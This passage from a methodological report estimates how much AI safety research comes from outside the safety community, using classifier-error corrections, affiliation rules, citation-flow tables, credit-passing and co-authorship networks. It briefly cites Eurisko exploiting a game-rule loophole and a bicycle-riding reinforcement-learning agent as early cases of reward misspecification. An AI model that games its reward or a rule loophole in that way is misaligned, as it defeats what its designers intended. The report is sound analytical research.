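The corrections matter less for 2026 because safety papers were more common by then, so false positives make up a smaller part of the flagged papers. The outside share still rises after the corrections.

With a 1% error rate, the outside share can be no lower than 66%, which is what it would be if every false positive came from outside. Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish many general machine learning papers, so some of the false positives are probably theirs. If a tenth of the false positives had a link, the outside share would be 69%. If false positives had links as often as real safety papers do, the correction would not change the outside share.

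The 1% guess is harder to judge because the tracker's report gives no error rate for its classifier, but tests on medical abstracts suggest that 1% could be too low. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* (Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four models could pick out trials of stem cell treatment after heart attacks. When the models read 100 abstracts at a time, they wrongly included between 2% and 7% of the irrelevant ones. Tran and colleagues used a small, older model to look for randomised trials among 6,377 papers on diabetes. The model found all 210 trials, about 3% of the papers, but it also flagged 870 other papers, so four-fifths of those it flagged were irrelevant.

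The tracker's classifier must have had a lower error rate than the 14% in the diabetes test. At 14%, it would have flagged about 7,500 papers by mistake, but it flagged only 2,328 in total. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) advise discarding error rates that, like this one, are incompatible with the observed share.

The yearly figures limit the error rate more tightly. At a 1% error rate, the classifier would have wrongly flagged about 27 papers in 2019, but it flagged only 9 in total that year. So if the rate was the same every year, it can't have been much above 0.3%. At 0.3%, the outside share would be 72%, or 69% after allowing for the missed links. The rate could average 1% only if it rose in later years, which it may have done, since recent papers on language models often mention safety in passing.

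Dobi and colleagues' rule of thumb is to correct a share once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of it. That threshold is about 0.4% for the tracker as a whole, 0.03% for 2019 and 0.8% for 2026, so an error rate that is harmless in the latest figures could make the earliest ones useless.

The classifier can also miss safety papers. If 1% of the 53,466 papers it didn't flag were safety papers, all written by outsiders, the outside share would rise from 74% to 79%. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows how easily such misses escape notice. A language model labelled 35,618 job advertisements by whether they offered remote work. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the office jobs, so a check of only the flagged advertisements would have found little wrong. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and the ones it missed paid better than the ones it caught. An estimate of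 the pay gap based on its labels was nearly 40% too low.

Similarly, a classifier could miss safety papers from outside the safety community more often than those from inside it. An abstract by someone in the community will usually contain the words the classifier looks for, but an abstract by a roboticist with a relevant result may not.

An audit could settle much of this with a few days' work. False positives are easy to measure because there are only 2,328 flagged papers to sample from. If people read 200 of them and found that 23% were wrongly flagged, the margin of error would be about 6 points either way. Misses take more effort to find. If 1% of the unflagged papers were misses, a random sample of 200 would contain only about two. Farahat's solution is to sample more heavily where misses are likely. In the tracker, those places are probably the classes for truthfulness, reliability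 and ethics, which the team describes as having fuzzy boundaries with safety. The readers shouldn't know who wrote the papers.

The sample also has to be big enough. In an HIV survey, 5.3% of 225 pregnant participants tested positive, which Edwards and colleagues corrected to 2.4%. The standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mostly because they took the false-positive rate from a study with only 32 uninfected people.

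### Who counts as linked

Even with a perfect classifier and a perfect search, the 74% outside share would depend on the list of organisations. The list counts everyone at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Mila, a large academic AI institute in Montreal, as inside, which lowers the outside share. Google DeepMind's staff appear on 107 of the safety papers and OpenAI's on 74, and the team credits Mila with leading 46. If none of these papers overlapped or had a link to another listed organisation, counting them all as outside would raise the outside share to about 84%. That figure is too high, because both companies have safety teams.

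The size of the drop depends on how many of the people there belong to the safety community, who may be a minority of company staff in general. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers papers on generative AI from five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and six American universities. Fewer than one in five of the companies' papers were about safety or reliability, even under a broad definition. The universities produced 795 such papers and the companies 383. The universities' 67% share of these papers is not the outside share, because the six universities include Berkeley, home of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and the study leaves out every other university and all the safety non-profits.

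The tracker's team also counts a paper as linked if at least one author has a listed affiliation or the acknowledgements mention a listed funder. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is credited in 120 papers. Counting such papers as entirely the safety community's work again lowers the outside share. Google DeepMind had staff among the authors on 107 papers but led only 42 of them.

Strauss and colleagues avoid this by dividing each paper among its authors, so a company with two of four authors is credited with half a paper. Doing so shrank their sample by around two-fifths. A similar cut would reduce the tracker's 600 linked papers to 360 and raise the outside share to 84%.

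The count also errs in the other direction. It treats people who identify with the safety community but have no job or grant from a listed organisation as outside, although this report's definition puts them inside. If such people wrote a tenth of the 1,700 unlinked papers, the outside share would be about 67%. Nobody knows the real fraction, and the obvious way to find out would be to survey the authors.

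### What the conferences leave out

Much of the safety community's work never reaches a conference. *Unintentional AI safety research*, a LessWrong post, cites a 2022 survey in which about half the respondents called the Alignment Forum their main place for sharing research. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* counted the output of AI companies, but a commenter noticed that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which the count had probably skipped. A bigger database won't necessarily help, since Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex and had to collect them from the company's website.

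Leaving out forums and blogs makes the outside share too high, possibly by a lot. *You should go to ML conferences*, another LessWrong post, gives a personal guess that conferences have two to three times as much safety-relevant work on present-day kinds of AI as the forums do. If that ratio held for the tracker's 2,300 papers, the forums would add the equivalent of 770 to 1,150 more. Counting all of those as inside work would lower the outside share to between 49% and 55%. This estimate is very rough, because it rests on one person's guess and counts some work twice when posts later become conference papers. Preprints and rejected papers are missing too, but people on both sides write those, so it isn't clear whether including them would raise or lower the outside share.

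Leaving out robotics conferences has the opposite effect, lowering the measured outside share. By Toner and Acharya's estimates, their reward-learning clusters, all from research on people and robots, held at least 2,500 relevant papers, more than all the safety papers in the tracker. If outsiders wrote all 2,500 and none were already in the tracker, adding them would raise the outside share to about 88%. Silva's ten conferences don't include a robotics conference either.

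The last bias comes from asking a classifier to find papers about safety, which can miss alignment-relevant results in papers that never mention it. *Unintentional AI safety research* gives the example of Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that won the US championship of a role-playing game in 1981 and 1982 by exploiting a loophole in the rules. This was an early case of what is now a central worry about AI, though Lenat hadn't set out to study safety. The same post cites a 1998 ICML paper, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, whose title doesn't suggest a link to safety, as a demonstration of what happens when designers specify a reward badly.

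Papers like these mostly come from outside the safety community, so leaving them out understates the outside share. A more sensitive classifier wouldn't fix this, because the bicycle paper does belong under general capabilities. ETO defines safety much more broadly and credits Carnegie Mellon University alone with 646 articles from 2019 to 2024. Its definition brings in some of this work but still requires safety to be an article's main subject.

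Of the papers at three conferences that appeared to be safety research, 74% therefore had no visible tie to the safety community. This figure doesn't measure the share of useful results that came from outside the community, because an interpretability paper that nobody reads again counts as much as one that changes how companies train their models.

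## Tracing influence through citations

Citations roughly show which papers later researchers built on. If alignment papers keep citing a method from robotics, the method probably helped. The simplest estimate of the outside share of influence is therefore the fraction of alignment papers' references that are to work from outside the AI safety community.

The share of references that go to work from outside the safety community depends on whose papers are counted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50% of the references in the safety community's alignment papers are to outside work, compared with 90% in other people's alignment papers. Counting only the community's papers gives an outside share of 50%, which measures how much the community draws on outside work. Counting all alignment papers measures how much alignment research as a whole draws on it. That share would be about 80% if outsiders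 write 74% of alignment papers, as the conference tracker suggests, and all reference lists are equally long.

### Citation-flow tables

A researcher builds a citation-flow table by sorting papers into groups, taking their reference lists from a database such as OpenAlex, and counting the references from each group to every other. The table below is an invented example with 10,000 papers and 10 references per paper. Every group except the first contains only papers from outside the AI safety community.

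| Citing group | Papers | To inside | To machine learning | To robotics | To other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | 1,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Machine learning | 6,000 | 1,200 | 48,000 | 1,800 | 9,000 |
| Robotics | 1,000 | 100 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 900 |
| Other fields | 2,000 | 200 | 5,000 | 600 | 14,200 |

Half of the inside papers' references go outside. Machine learning gets twice as many of them as robotics, but it also has six times as many papers, so somebody who picked references at random would cite it six times as often. To adjust for this, one can divide the observed number of citations by the number that chance would produce. If group i has Nᵢ of the N papers, group j has Nⱼ, and there are C citations in total, the expected number from i to j is

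Eᵢⱼ = (Nᵢ / N) × (Nⱼ / N) × C.

Inside papers cite machine learning 3,000 times, compared with 6,000 expected by chance, so the ratio of observed to expected citations is 0.5. They cite robotics 1,500 times, compared with 1,000 expected, a ratio of 1.5. Relative to its size, robotics is therefore three times as prominent in the safety community's references as machine learning. The raw counts still give the outside share, but the ratio is more useful for deciding which outside field to watch. Citations in the other direction need a separate ratio, because robotics papers cite inside papers only a tenth as often as expected by chance.

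Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, calculated such ratios for 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. Computer vision papers cited one another 5.3 times as often as expected, and language-processing papers 4.6 times. Over the whole period, only vision papers cited another subfield more often than expected, citing machine learning papers at 1.1 times the expected rate. Machine learning papers cited each of the other subfields at no more than 0.3 times the expected rate. Vision researchers thus relied on machine learning far more than the reverse, and their ratio of citations to machine learning rose over time from 0.8 to 1.3.

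Li and colleagues describe a baseline that holds fixed how many citations each subfield makes and receives, but their formula uses numbers of papers instead. As a result, a subfield will seem strongly connected to everything if its papers have unusually long reference lists, and isolated even from itself if its papers attract few citations. This may be why papers from the two general AI conferences cited one another only 0.4 times as often as expected. For a safety corpus, a baseline using each group's share of citations made and received would be better.

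The comparison also has no category for safety. It counts every paper at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS as machine learning, including the safety papers in the conference tracker.

### Prominence and diversity

*We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) is the best model for a study of alignment. It examines which fields influence research on natural language processing, using Semantic Scholar to find the 3.1 million citations made by about 77,000 papers from the field's main archive and the 1.8 million citations those papers received. A classifier with 86% accuracy assigned papers to 23 broad fields.

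They measured relative citational prominence, which compares how much language-processing papers cite a field with how much other papers do. For a field f,

prominence(f) = X(f) − Y(f),

where X(f) is the percentage of language processing's citations that go to f, and Y(f) is the average of the same percentage across the 23 fields. Computer science had a prominence of 73.9 percentage points. Linguistics, the academic study of language, had only 6.3. Psychology had −5.0, although it was the third most cited field outside computer science, because other fields cite psychology even more.

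When there are only a few groups, one group's citations to itself can distort this measure. In the invented table, 15% of inside papers' references go to robotics. The shares for the other three groups are 3%, 60% and 3%, an average of 22%, so robotics has a prominence of −7 points even though inside papers cite it more than its size predicts. Without the 60%, which is robotics citing itself, the average falls to 3% and the prominence rises to 12 points. One field's citations to itself have much less effect on an average across 23 fields, but a safety study with four or five groups should exclude them.

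Wahle and colleagues also calculated a diversity index,

D = 1 − Σ p²,

where p is the share of citations that goes to each field. D is the chance that two citations picked at random go to different fields. It is zero if every citation goes to one field and approaches 1 if citations spread evenly over many. The inside papers in the invented table send 50% of their references to inside work, 30% to machine learning, 15% to robotics and 5% to other fields, so D is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.0225 + 0.0025), or 0.635.

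The index does not measure the outside share. If 50% of the same papers' references went to machine learning and 30% to inside work, D would still be 0.635, but the outside share would be 70% instead of 50%. D also depends on how finely the fields are divided. Splitting machine learning's original 30% into two fields of 15% each raises D to 0.68, even though the references are the same.

The index for references made by language-processing papers, which reflects where the field gets its ideas, fell by about 0.18 between 1980 and 2020, a large decline. The headline result is a larger fall, from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, but the detailed results show that 0.31 is the value for citations the field receives, which reflect its influence on others.

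Citations to other language-processing papers also rose from 5% of the field's direct citations in 1980 to 20% in 2000 and 40% in 2020. Wahle and colleagues worry that the field has become insular, but they also suggest that a growing field has more of its own work to cite, and that researchers may cite a recent paper from their own field instead of the outside original it cites. The same could easily happen in alignment, where most of the safety papers at leading conferences are less than two years old. A falling outside share of citations would then be poor evidence that outside work had stopped mattering.

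The results also depend on how the cited papers are labelled. In *How do life sciences cite social sciences?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues labelled references by content, journal and the first author's department. They found that 7.8% of life science papers from 2018 cited social science if all three labels had to agree, and 28% did if one was enough. A safety study that labels cited papers by topic, venue or employer could get differences just as large.

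Zhou and colleagues also distinguish the percentage of references that go to a field from the percentage of papers that cite the field at least once. When references are classified by content, social science accounts for 1.5% of references but is cited in 14.7% of papers. For alignment, only the percentage of references would be informative, since almost every alignment paper cites something from outside the safety community.

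### Following citations over several generations

Counts of direct citations leave out indirect influence. If a safety researcher adapts a method from robotics and later papers cite only the adaptation, the count gives the roboticist almost no credit. Franceschet and Colavizza (2020), in *Quantifying the higher-order influence of scientific publications*, estimate that 42% of the influence they measured among academic disciplines comes through indirect citations.

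Main path analysis is a way to identify the most important chain of citations in a field's history. According to *Order in Innovation* (2023), researchers first used it to trace the advances that led to the discovery of DNA's structure. In its most common form, researchers draw a link from each cited paper to the paper that cites it, then count how many complete chains, from the oldest paper to the newest, include each link. Suppose two chains lead from the oldest paper to paper D, paper E cites D, and two chains lead from E to the newest paper. The link between D and E then lies on 2 × 2 = 4 complete chains. The main path is the chain whose links have the highest total count.

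This works only if no chain of citations loops back on itself, a problem that *Efficient Algorithms for Citation Network Analysis* discusses. Loops are likely in alignment because researchers keep revising their preprints, so two papers can cite each other. Whoever does the counting has to remove the loops first.

Main paths help find papers that a historian of the field should read, but they estimate the outside share poorly. Price and Evans (2025), in *Understanding Main Path Analysis*, tested the method on more than 20 real networks and concluded that a single path leaves out many papers of similar importance. In one of their small examples, two chains that differ by a single paper tie for the main path. If a roboticist wrote the differing paper in one chain and a safety researcher wrote the one in the other, the outside share of the main path would depend on how the software broke the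 tie. Price and Evans recommend keeping every paper on any of the chains with the most links, which is simpler and includes more of the important papers.

Another method uses every citation chain at once by passing credit back through references. The newest paper starts with one unit of credit, keeps a fixed fraction and splits the rest equally among the papers it cites. Each cited paper does the same with the credit it receives. Papers with no references in the data keep all the credit they receive.

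Suppose that an inside paper T cites A, which is outside, and B, which is inside. B cites A and C, both outside.

| Paper | Each citing paper keeps half | Each citing paper keeps a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| T (inside) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B (inside) | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| A (outside) | 0.3125 | 0.56 |
| C (outside) | 0.0625 | 0.16 |
| Outside share | 37.5% | 72% |

Both columns use the same citations. The outside share nearly doubles because the fraction of credit that each paper keeps changes between columns, and no citation database contains that fraction. Some of the difference comes from T's own credit, which counts as inside by construction. A and C have 75% or 90% of the credit that T passes on, depending on the column. This is the better figure to report when measuring what T owes to earlier work.

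della Briotta Parolo, Kujala and colleagues (2019), in *Going beneath the shoulders of giants*, followed influence through about 35 million papers on the assumption that a paper adds nothing of its own. This was reasonable for their purpose, which was to compare how far the influence of different papers spreads. Roy Glauber's 1963 physics paper, for example, which won him a Nobel Prize, had 473 direct citations by 2008 but was connected to millions of papers through chains. Papers associated with Nobel Prizes ranked higher by this measure than by citation counts, which is some evidence that indirect citations contain real information.

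If citing papers keep none of the credit in the example above, though, the outside share is 100%. With data going back far enough, the share would be close to 100% for almost any alignment paper, because the organised safety community began only in 2000 and its first papers had to cite outside work.

The fraction should therefore be above zero, but there is little evidence of how large it is. On a long chain, credit travels an average of one step if each paper keeps half of it and four steps if each keeps a fifth. Maslov (2009), in *Promise and Pitfalls of Extending Google's PageRank Algorithm to Citation Networks*, says that researchers usually follow considerably fewer than six citation links. If credit travels about as far as researchers follow links, each paper keeps more than a seventh of it, so both columns of the table remain plausible.

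The fraction of credit a paper keeps can also vary between papers. If B is a survey that only summarises A and C, it arguably deserves no credit. If T keeps half and B keeps nothing, the outside share rises from 37.5% to 50%. Surveys are common in alignment and convenient to cite, so a study should probably treat them separately.

Despite these problems, passing credit back can find outside papers that a simple citation count would miss. Google's PageRank algorithm ranks web pages in a similar way. *Finding Scientific Gems with Google* reports that PageRank, applied to 353,268 physics papers, picked out some that had modest citation counts but were known to physicists everywhere. The same approach could find an obscure robotics paper that a famous alignment paper built on.

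### How many citations mark real influence

All of these methods treat a citation as a sign of influence, but most citations are weak signs. In *Measuring academic influence* (2015), Zhu, Turney and colleagues asked 40 researchers, 30 of them computer scientists, which references had been essential to their own papers. Across 100 papers, the researchers named 322 of 3,143 references (10.3%), or about three per paper. However, the form included a statement that most papers depend on one to four essential references, which may have pushed their answers towards three.

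For *Identifying Meaningful Citations*, Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni (2015) had an expert label 465 citations between language-processing papers. In 14.6% of cases, the citing paper used or extended the earlier work. The rest were comparisons or mentions of related work. When two experts labelled some of the same citations, they agreed on 94% of them. *Incidental or influential?* (Pride and Knoth, 2017) reports that studies with human judges found that between 10.3% and 17.9% of citations were of the first kind, where the citing paper used or extended the earlier work.

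A much larger survey found more influence, mostly because it set a lower threshold for what counted. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, asked 9,380 authors in many fields how much 17,154 references had influenced the research choices in their papers. Respondents said that 54% of the references had minor or very minor influence. The other 46% had at least a moderate influence, such as prompting an additional analysis.

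Excluding references that don't reflect real influence changes the outside share only if it removes a different fraction of the references to inside work than of those to outside work. The invented table has 5,000 references from inside papers to inside work and 5,000 to outside work. If 20% of the references to inside work and 10% of those to outside work reflect real influence, the outside share falls from 50% to 33%. If the percentages are reversed, it rises to 67%.

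Teplitskiy and colleagues found that a reference to a paper with 1,000 citations had a 15.6% chance of being a major influence, compared with 6.2% for a paper with a single citation. This is one reason to expect the outside share of major influences to differ from the outside share of references, since outside fields such as computer vision are large and have many famous papers. In an extreme case where half of the references went to outside papers with 1,000 citations each and half to inside papers with one, the outside share of major influences would be 72%.

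A paper's fame could distort the respondents' answers. When the survey showed them how often a paper had been cited, they thought less of lightly cited papers. The survey also covered science in general, and safety researchers may cite differently.

A simple filter is to count how often a paper mentions each reference in its main text. This was among the best predictors in both of the 2015 studies. Zhu and colleagues suggest, among other rules, counting a citation only if the citing paper mentions the work more than once, since an author will rarely return to a reference included only as a formality. But mentions are hard to count automatically. Pride and Knoth checked two programs that extract citations from PDF files against a manual count for ten papers, and the better program got the number exactly right for only 40% of them.

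Valenzuela and colleagues built a classifier that identifies important citations from a dozen clues, including the section in which a citation appears. It could find 90% of the important citations, but about a third of those it flagged were unimportant. One clue was whether the citing and cited papers shared an author. A safety study should leave that clue out, because safety researchers who cite their own earlier papers are mostly citing work from inside the community, so a filter that favours shared authors would automatically lower the measured outside share. The evidence for the clue is also mixed, since Zhu and colleagues found almost no correlation between self-citation and influence.

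Language models could apply the stricter test in *PST-Bench* (2024), which is whether a paper's main idea or method came from a reference and whether the paper would have been impossible without it. Searching for phrases such as "inspired by" misses many of these references, according to *OAG-Bench* (2024). In the same comparison, a small model trained for the task did better than GPT-4, but GPT-4 is now several generations old, so it would be worth repeating the test with a current model and asking authors to check the results.

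### Gaps in alignment's citation record

Forum posts can influence a paper without appearing in citation data, either because the researcher doesn't cite the post or because the database drops the reference. Nobody seems to have measured how often either happens.

Missing forum posts can change the outside share considerably. If B in the earlier example is a forum post that the database lacks, T appears to cite only A. The outside share then rises from 37.5% to 50% if papers keep half the credit, or from 72% to 80% if they keep a fifth. C gets no credit, because it influenced T only through B. Missing posts can therefore hide outside work as well as inside work, even though the outside share rises in this example.

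Courtesy citations could raise or lower the outside share. In a small community, safety researchers may cite colleagues' papers to be polite or to show familiarity with the field. When they submit to a large machine learning conference, reviewers may expect citations to well-known outside papers. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which about 60% of authors said that somebody had pressed them to add references during peer review. In their own survey, references that authors discovered at that stage had the lowest quality ratings. Counting only references that a paper mentions more than once should remove many courtesy citations of both kinds.

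Some ideas are so familiar that nobody cites their source. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science* (2023) describes a way to find such cases by searching the full text of papers for passages that use an idea's usual name without citing the work that introduced it. Citation counts miss more of an idea's influence as more researchers use it. A paper on training chatbots with human feedback may use reinforcement learning throughout and never cite the people who invented it. Because the safety community is young and took most of its basic tools from older fields, citation counts probably understate the share of progress that comes from outside it. Comparing the text of papers can recover some of this influence.

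### The missing study

No published study seems to have built a table of citation flows for a corpus of safety papers, with work labeled as coming from inside or outside the safety community. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) came close, but used co-authorship instead, on the grounds that citations are a noisy and imperfect sign of how researchers receive one another's ideas. That is a fair objection to using citations alone, but co-authorship can't reveal influence between people who never work together. An alignment researcher who uses a method from a 1990s robotics paper, for example, has probably never met its authors.

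Such a study could start with the roughly 2,300 safety papers already sorted in the conference tracker by whether they have a link to the safety community. If they have about 31 references each, like the papers in Zhu and colleagues' sample, the study would require labeling roughly 71,000 references by the same rule. This is feasible with a language model and a careful audit.

A survey would be a cheaper way to start. Researchers could choose 200 safety papers at random and ask whoever wrote them which earlier works had been essential, without suggesting how many to name. If respondents named just over three works per paper, the survey would yield about 640. The margin of error on the share from outside the safety community would then be about 4 percentage points, or somewhat more because works named by the same person tend to be alike. Respondents could also name forum posts, textbooks and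 conversations, which reference lists often leave out.

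## Tracing influence through co-authors and career moves

Researchers also pick up ideas from the people they work with. A roboticist who writes a paper with a safety researcher, or who joins a safety team, may pass on methods that never appear in a reference list. Publication records show who wrote with whom, and with more effort we can also use them to find out who changed fields.

### How a co-authorship network works

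A co-authorship network links every two people who have written a paper together. Newman built such networks for physics, biomedicine and computer science in *Who is the best connected scientist?*, using papers from 1995 to 1999. He noticed that the links differ a good deal in strength. Two people who write a paper with no other co-authors nearly always know each other, but a physics paper with 1,000 authors creates 499,500 links, many of them between people who have never met.

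Newman gave the link between any two co-authors of a paper a weight of 1/(n − 1), where n is the paper's number of authors, as if every author divided their time equally among the others. He then added the weights from all the papers that two people wrote together. In his example, two researchers have written three papers together, one with four authors, one with two and one with three, so their link has a weight of 1/3 + 1 + 1/2, or about 1.8.

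A network of AI safety papers discussed below uses 1/√(n − 1) instead. The doctoral students who built it attribute this formula to Newman, but the formula in his paper has no square root. For a paper with five authors, Newman's formula gives each link a weight of 0.25 and the students' formula gives 0.5.

| Authors on the paper | Link weight, 1/(n − 1) | Link weight, 1/√(n − 1) | One author's links in total, 1/(n − 1) | One author's links in total, 1/√(n − 1) |
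|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 26 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| 101 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

Every co-authored paper adds the same amount to an author's total with Newman's weights, but with the square root, a paper with 101 authors adds ten times as much as a paper with two. Papers from AI companies can have very long author lists, so the choice of weights affects how prominent their researchers look.

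Homophily, the fraction of links that join members of the same group, is the simplest measure of separation, but it means little without a baseline. If people choose co-authors at random, homophily is 50% when two groups are the same size and 82% when one group has 90% of the people.

Other measures use shortest paths. The distance between two people is the smallest number of links connecting them or, in a weighted network, the smallest total length, where a link's length is 1 divided by its weight. A person's betweenness is the number of shortest paths between other people that run through them. Bridge authors have high betweenness, but so do many other prominent scientists. In Newman's physics network, an average of 64% of the shortest paths to a scientist ran through just one of that scientist's collaborators. So it isn't surprising when many of the shortest paths in a research network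 run through a few people.

Randomised versions of the network provide a baseline. One method is to shuffle the group labels among authors and leave the links unchanged. Another is to rewire the links at random while keeping each author's number of links the same, which shows how much of a result comes from a few people being very well connected.

### Safety and ethics researchers

The largest study of this kind is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Their author network contains the 4,564 people who wrote at least two of these papers. In this network, 83.1% of links joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers, a measure called homophily.

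Random links would give about 51%, based on the separate figures for the two groups. But part of the difference comes from how Roytburg and Miller labelled people. They labelled each paper by whether it contained safety keywords, ethics keywords or both, and each author by the keywords in all their papers. An author's label and links therefore come from the same papers, which raises homophily even if nobody prefers to work within their own field.

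A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. In it, researchers choose co-authors without regard to field, and each writes three papers with different people. A coin toss decides whether a paper is about safety or ethics, and each researcher gets the label that fits most of their papers. Two people who share a paper then have the same label 62.5% of the time. Shuffling the researchers' labels would give 50%, so a standard test would find a divide where none exists. A fairer test would shuffle the topics among the papers and then relabel the researchers. The 83.1% is high enough that some of the divide would probably remain.

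It also matters how the analysis treats authors who work on both subjects, since they make up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as links between people "exclusively focused" on one field, but this can't be right. A researcher with only safety keywords can't have written a paper with one who has only ethics keywords, because the paper's keywords would count for both of them. Every link between the two fields must therefore involve at least one author with a mixed record. The published percentages are also exactly consistent with each author being assigned to a single field, so the calculation seems to have put mixed authors in whichever field they were closer to.

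The study's other main finding is that most connections between safety and ethics researchers run through a few authors. The best-connected 5%, about 228 people, were on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two groups. These figures are for authors, as a table caption in the version published in 2026 shows, although the abstract says "just 5% of papers" account for more than 85% of the connections.

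| Share of safety–ethics paths through the best-connected authors | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing 100 authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| Top 5%, after removing 200 authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Random labels give 86.4%, which makes the 88.1% less striking. Any two groups of this size in the same network would depend on mostly the same people.

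Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection is unusually fragile, but their table doesn't support their claim that removing the best-connected authors does more damage in the real network than in the random ones. Removing 200 authors lowers the share of paths through the top 5% by 37 percentage points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links. The rise in homophily is better evidence that these authors matter. It goes from 83.1% to 89.7% without the top 200 and to 90.7% without the top 400, so the people with the most co-authors provide more than their share of the links between fields.

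Safety and ethics researchers are only moderately far apart. Five or fewer links connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the field labels are assigned at random. Only 15.0% of pairs within ethics are that close, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

These figures compare two subjects, so none of them estimates the outside share, which depends on who belongs to the safety community. The twelve conferences also don't include one on robotics. The "safety" side of the network contains a lot of work that the safety community might not recognise as its own. When Silva re-sorted 1,882 of the safety papers under a narrower definition, only 27% still counted as safety, while 31% were about the reliability of ordinary systems and 32% were general machine learning. The 83.1% doesn't measure citations either, since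 people who never write together may still read and cite each other.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to analyze about 3,500 AI safety and ethics papers. It found that 40% of the safety papers and 25% of the ethics papers referred to the other field at least once. Most of these references were superficial, and only 163 papers engaged with the other field in much more depth. The count of 163 is rough because the researchers' own ratings agreed only moderately with the model's until they had read its reasons.

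Contact between the two fields also varied by topic. About a quarter of the 59 papers that did most to connect the fields dealt with reward modelling, compared with a tenth of the papers that barely engaged with the other field. None of the 59 dealt with robustness against attack, but a fifth of the second group did. Researchers measuring influence from outside the safety community should therefore expect different results for reward learning and robustness, and report them separately.

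The same kind of network could compare the safety community with outside researchers if it labelled each author as inside or outside the community and included robotics conferences. The labels should come from each person's own jobs, grants and statements, because labels taken from a paper's acknowledgements, as in the conference tracker, would be the same for everyone on the paper and would again overstate homophily.

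### A network of 200 safety papers

Social science doctoral students at Columbia University have mapped AI safety on its own. Their network covers 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. They chose the papers by hand to capture what practitioners see as the canon. They started from landmark papers and checked their choices against four expert reading lists.

In a second network, the students linked institutions instead of people. If a paper has *a* authors from one institution and *b* from another, the link between the two gets a weight of ln(1 + *ab*). Ten authors split evenly between two institutions therefore create a stronger link (3.3) than nine from one and one from the other (2.3).

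Elite universities were the most central institutions, with strong links to other well-connected institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each produced more papers than any university but ranked much lower in centrality. The students took this as a sign that company researchers mostly write with their own colleagues. Overall, institutions were only slightly more likely than by chance to work with others of their own type, such as companies with companies. The students compare AI safety to a trading zone, where universities, companies and non-profits exchange knowledge, money and computing power but remain independent.

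They also found that a small group of people with several affiliations connected the author network. Fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation across their papers, but they made up over 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness. (That top group must be smaller than a quarter of the network, probably because most authors have a betweenness of zero.) Most people with several affiliations were established researchers who had moved between universities and industry in mid-career.

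These authors are prominent partly because having several papers makes people more likely both to be bridges and to have several affiliations. An author with only one paper in the corpus can't be a bridge, because all their co-authors are already linked to each other through that paper. An author also needs at least two papers to have different affiliations on different papers. To find out whether changing jobs itself matters, the students could compare these authors with others who wrote just as many papers but stayed in one place.

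More than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network, but this is also less informative than it sounds, because Newman found that 93% of authors were connected in a biomedical network of over a million.

When the students asked for comments, several readers objected that 200 papers were too few. One pointed out that the training programme MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and guessed that including similar programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. Another noted that one paper in the corpus, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had around 5,000 citations, so the canon was a small and unusual part of the literature. The students agreed that they needed a larger corpus and planned to repeat the analysis on one. They had avoided selecting papers by keyword because they feared it would distort the picture of such a fragmented field.

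Besides sample size, the objection about training programmes concerns affiliation. These programmes borrow mentors from universities and companies, and their participants often list the university where they study. Universities may therefore look central partly because they get credit for work that a safety programme organised. The students accepted that this was possible and said they would check.

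The same problem could distort the outside share by putting papers on the wrong side. A participant who lists only a university looks like an outsider, even if a safety programme paid for the whole project. A canon chosen by safety researchers has the opposite bias, because it includes outside work only if the safety community already values it. A roboticist whose methods reached the community through somebody else's paper will probably be missing from the canon.

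One reader suggested adding citations. The students replied that they had considered it, but that citations of old and new papers are hard to compare and a citation is more ambiguous than a decision to write a paper together. They also said they were studying how people collaborate, not who influences whom, so their network shouldn't be read as a map of influence.

### Following people between fields

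Besides co-authorship, one can study what researchers worked on before and after entering a field. Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky did this for language processing in *Towards a Computational History of the ACL* (2012), using about 13,000 papers from the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They assigned each paper one or more topics with a topic model, which finds recurring themes from the words in a set of texts. They then divided the years after 1980 into three-year periods and counted how many authors wrote on one topic in one period and on another in the next.

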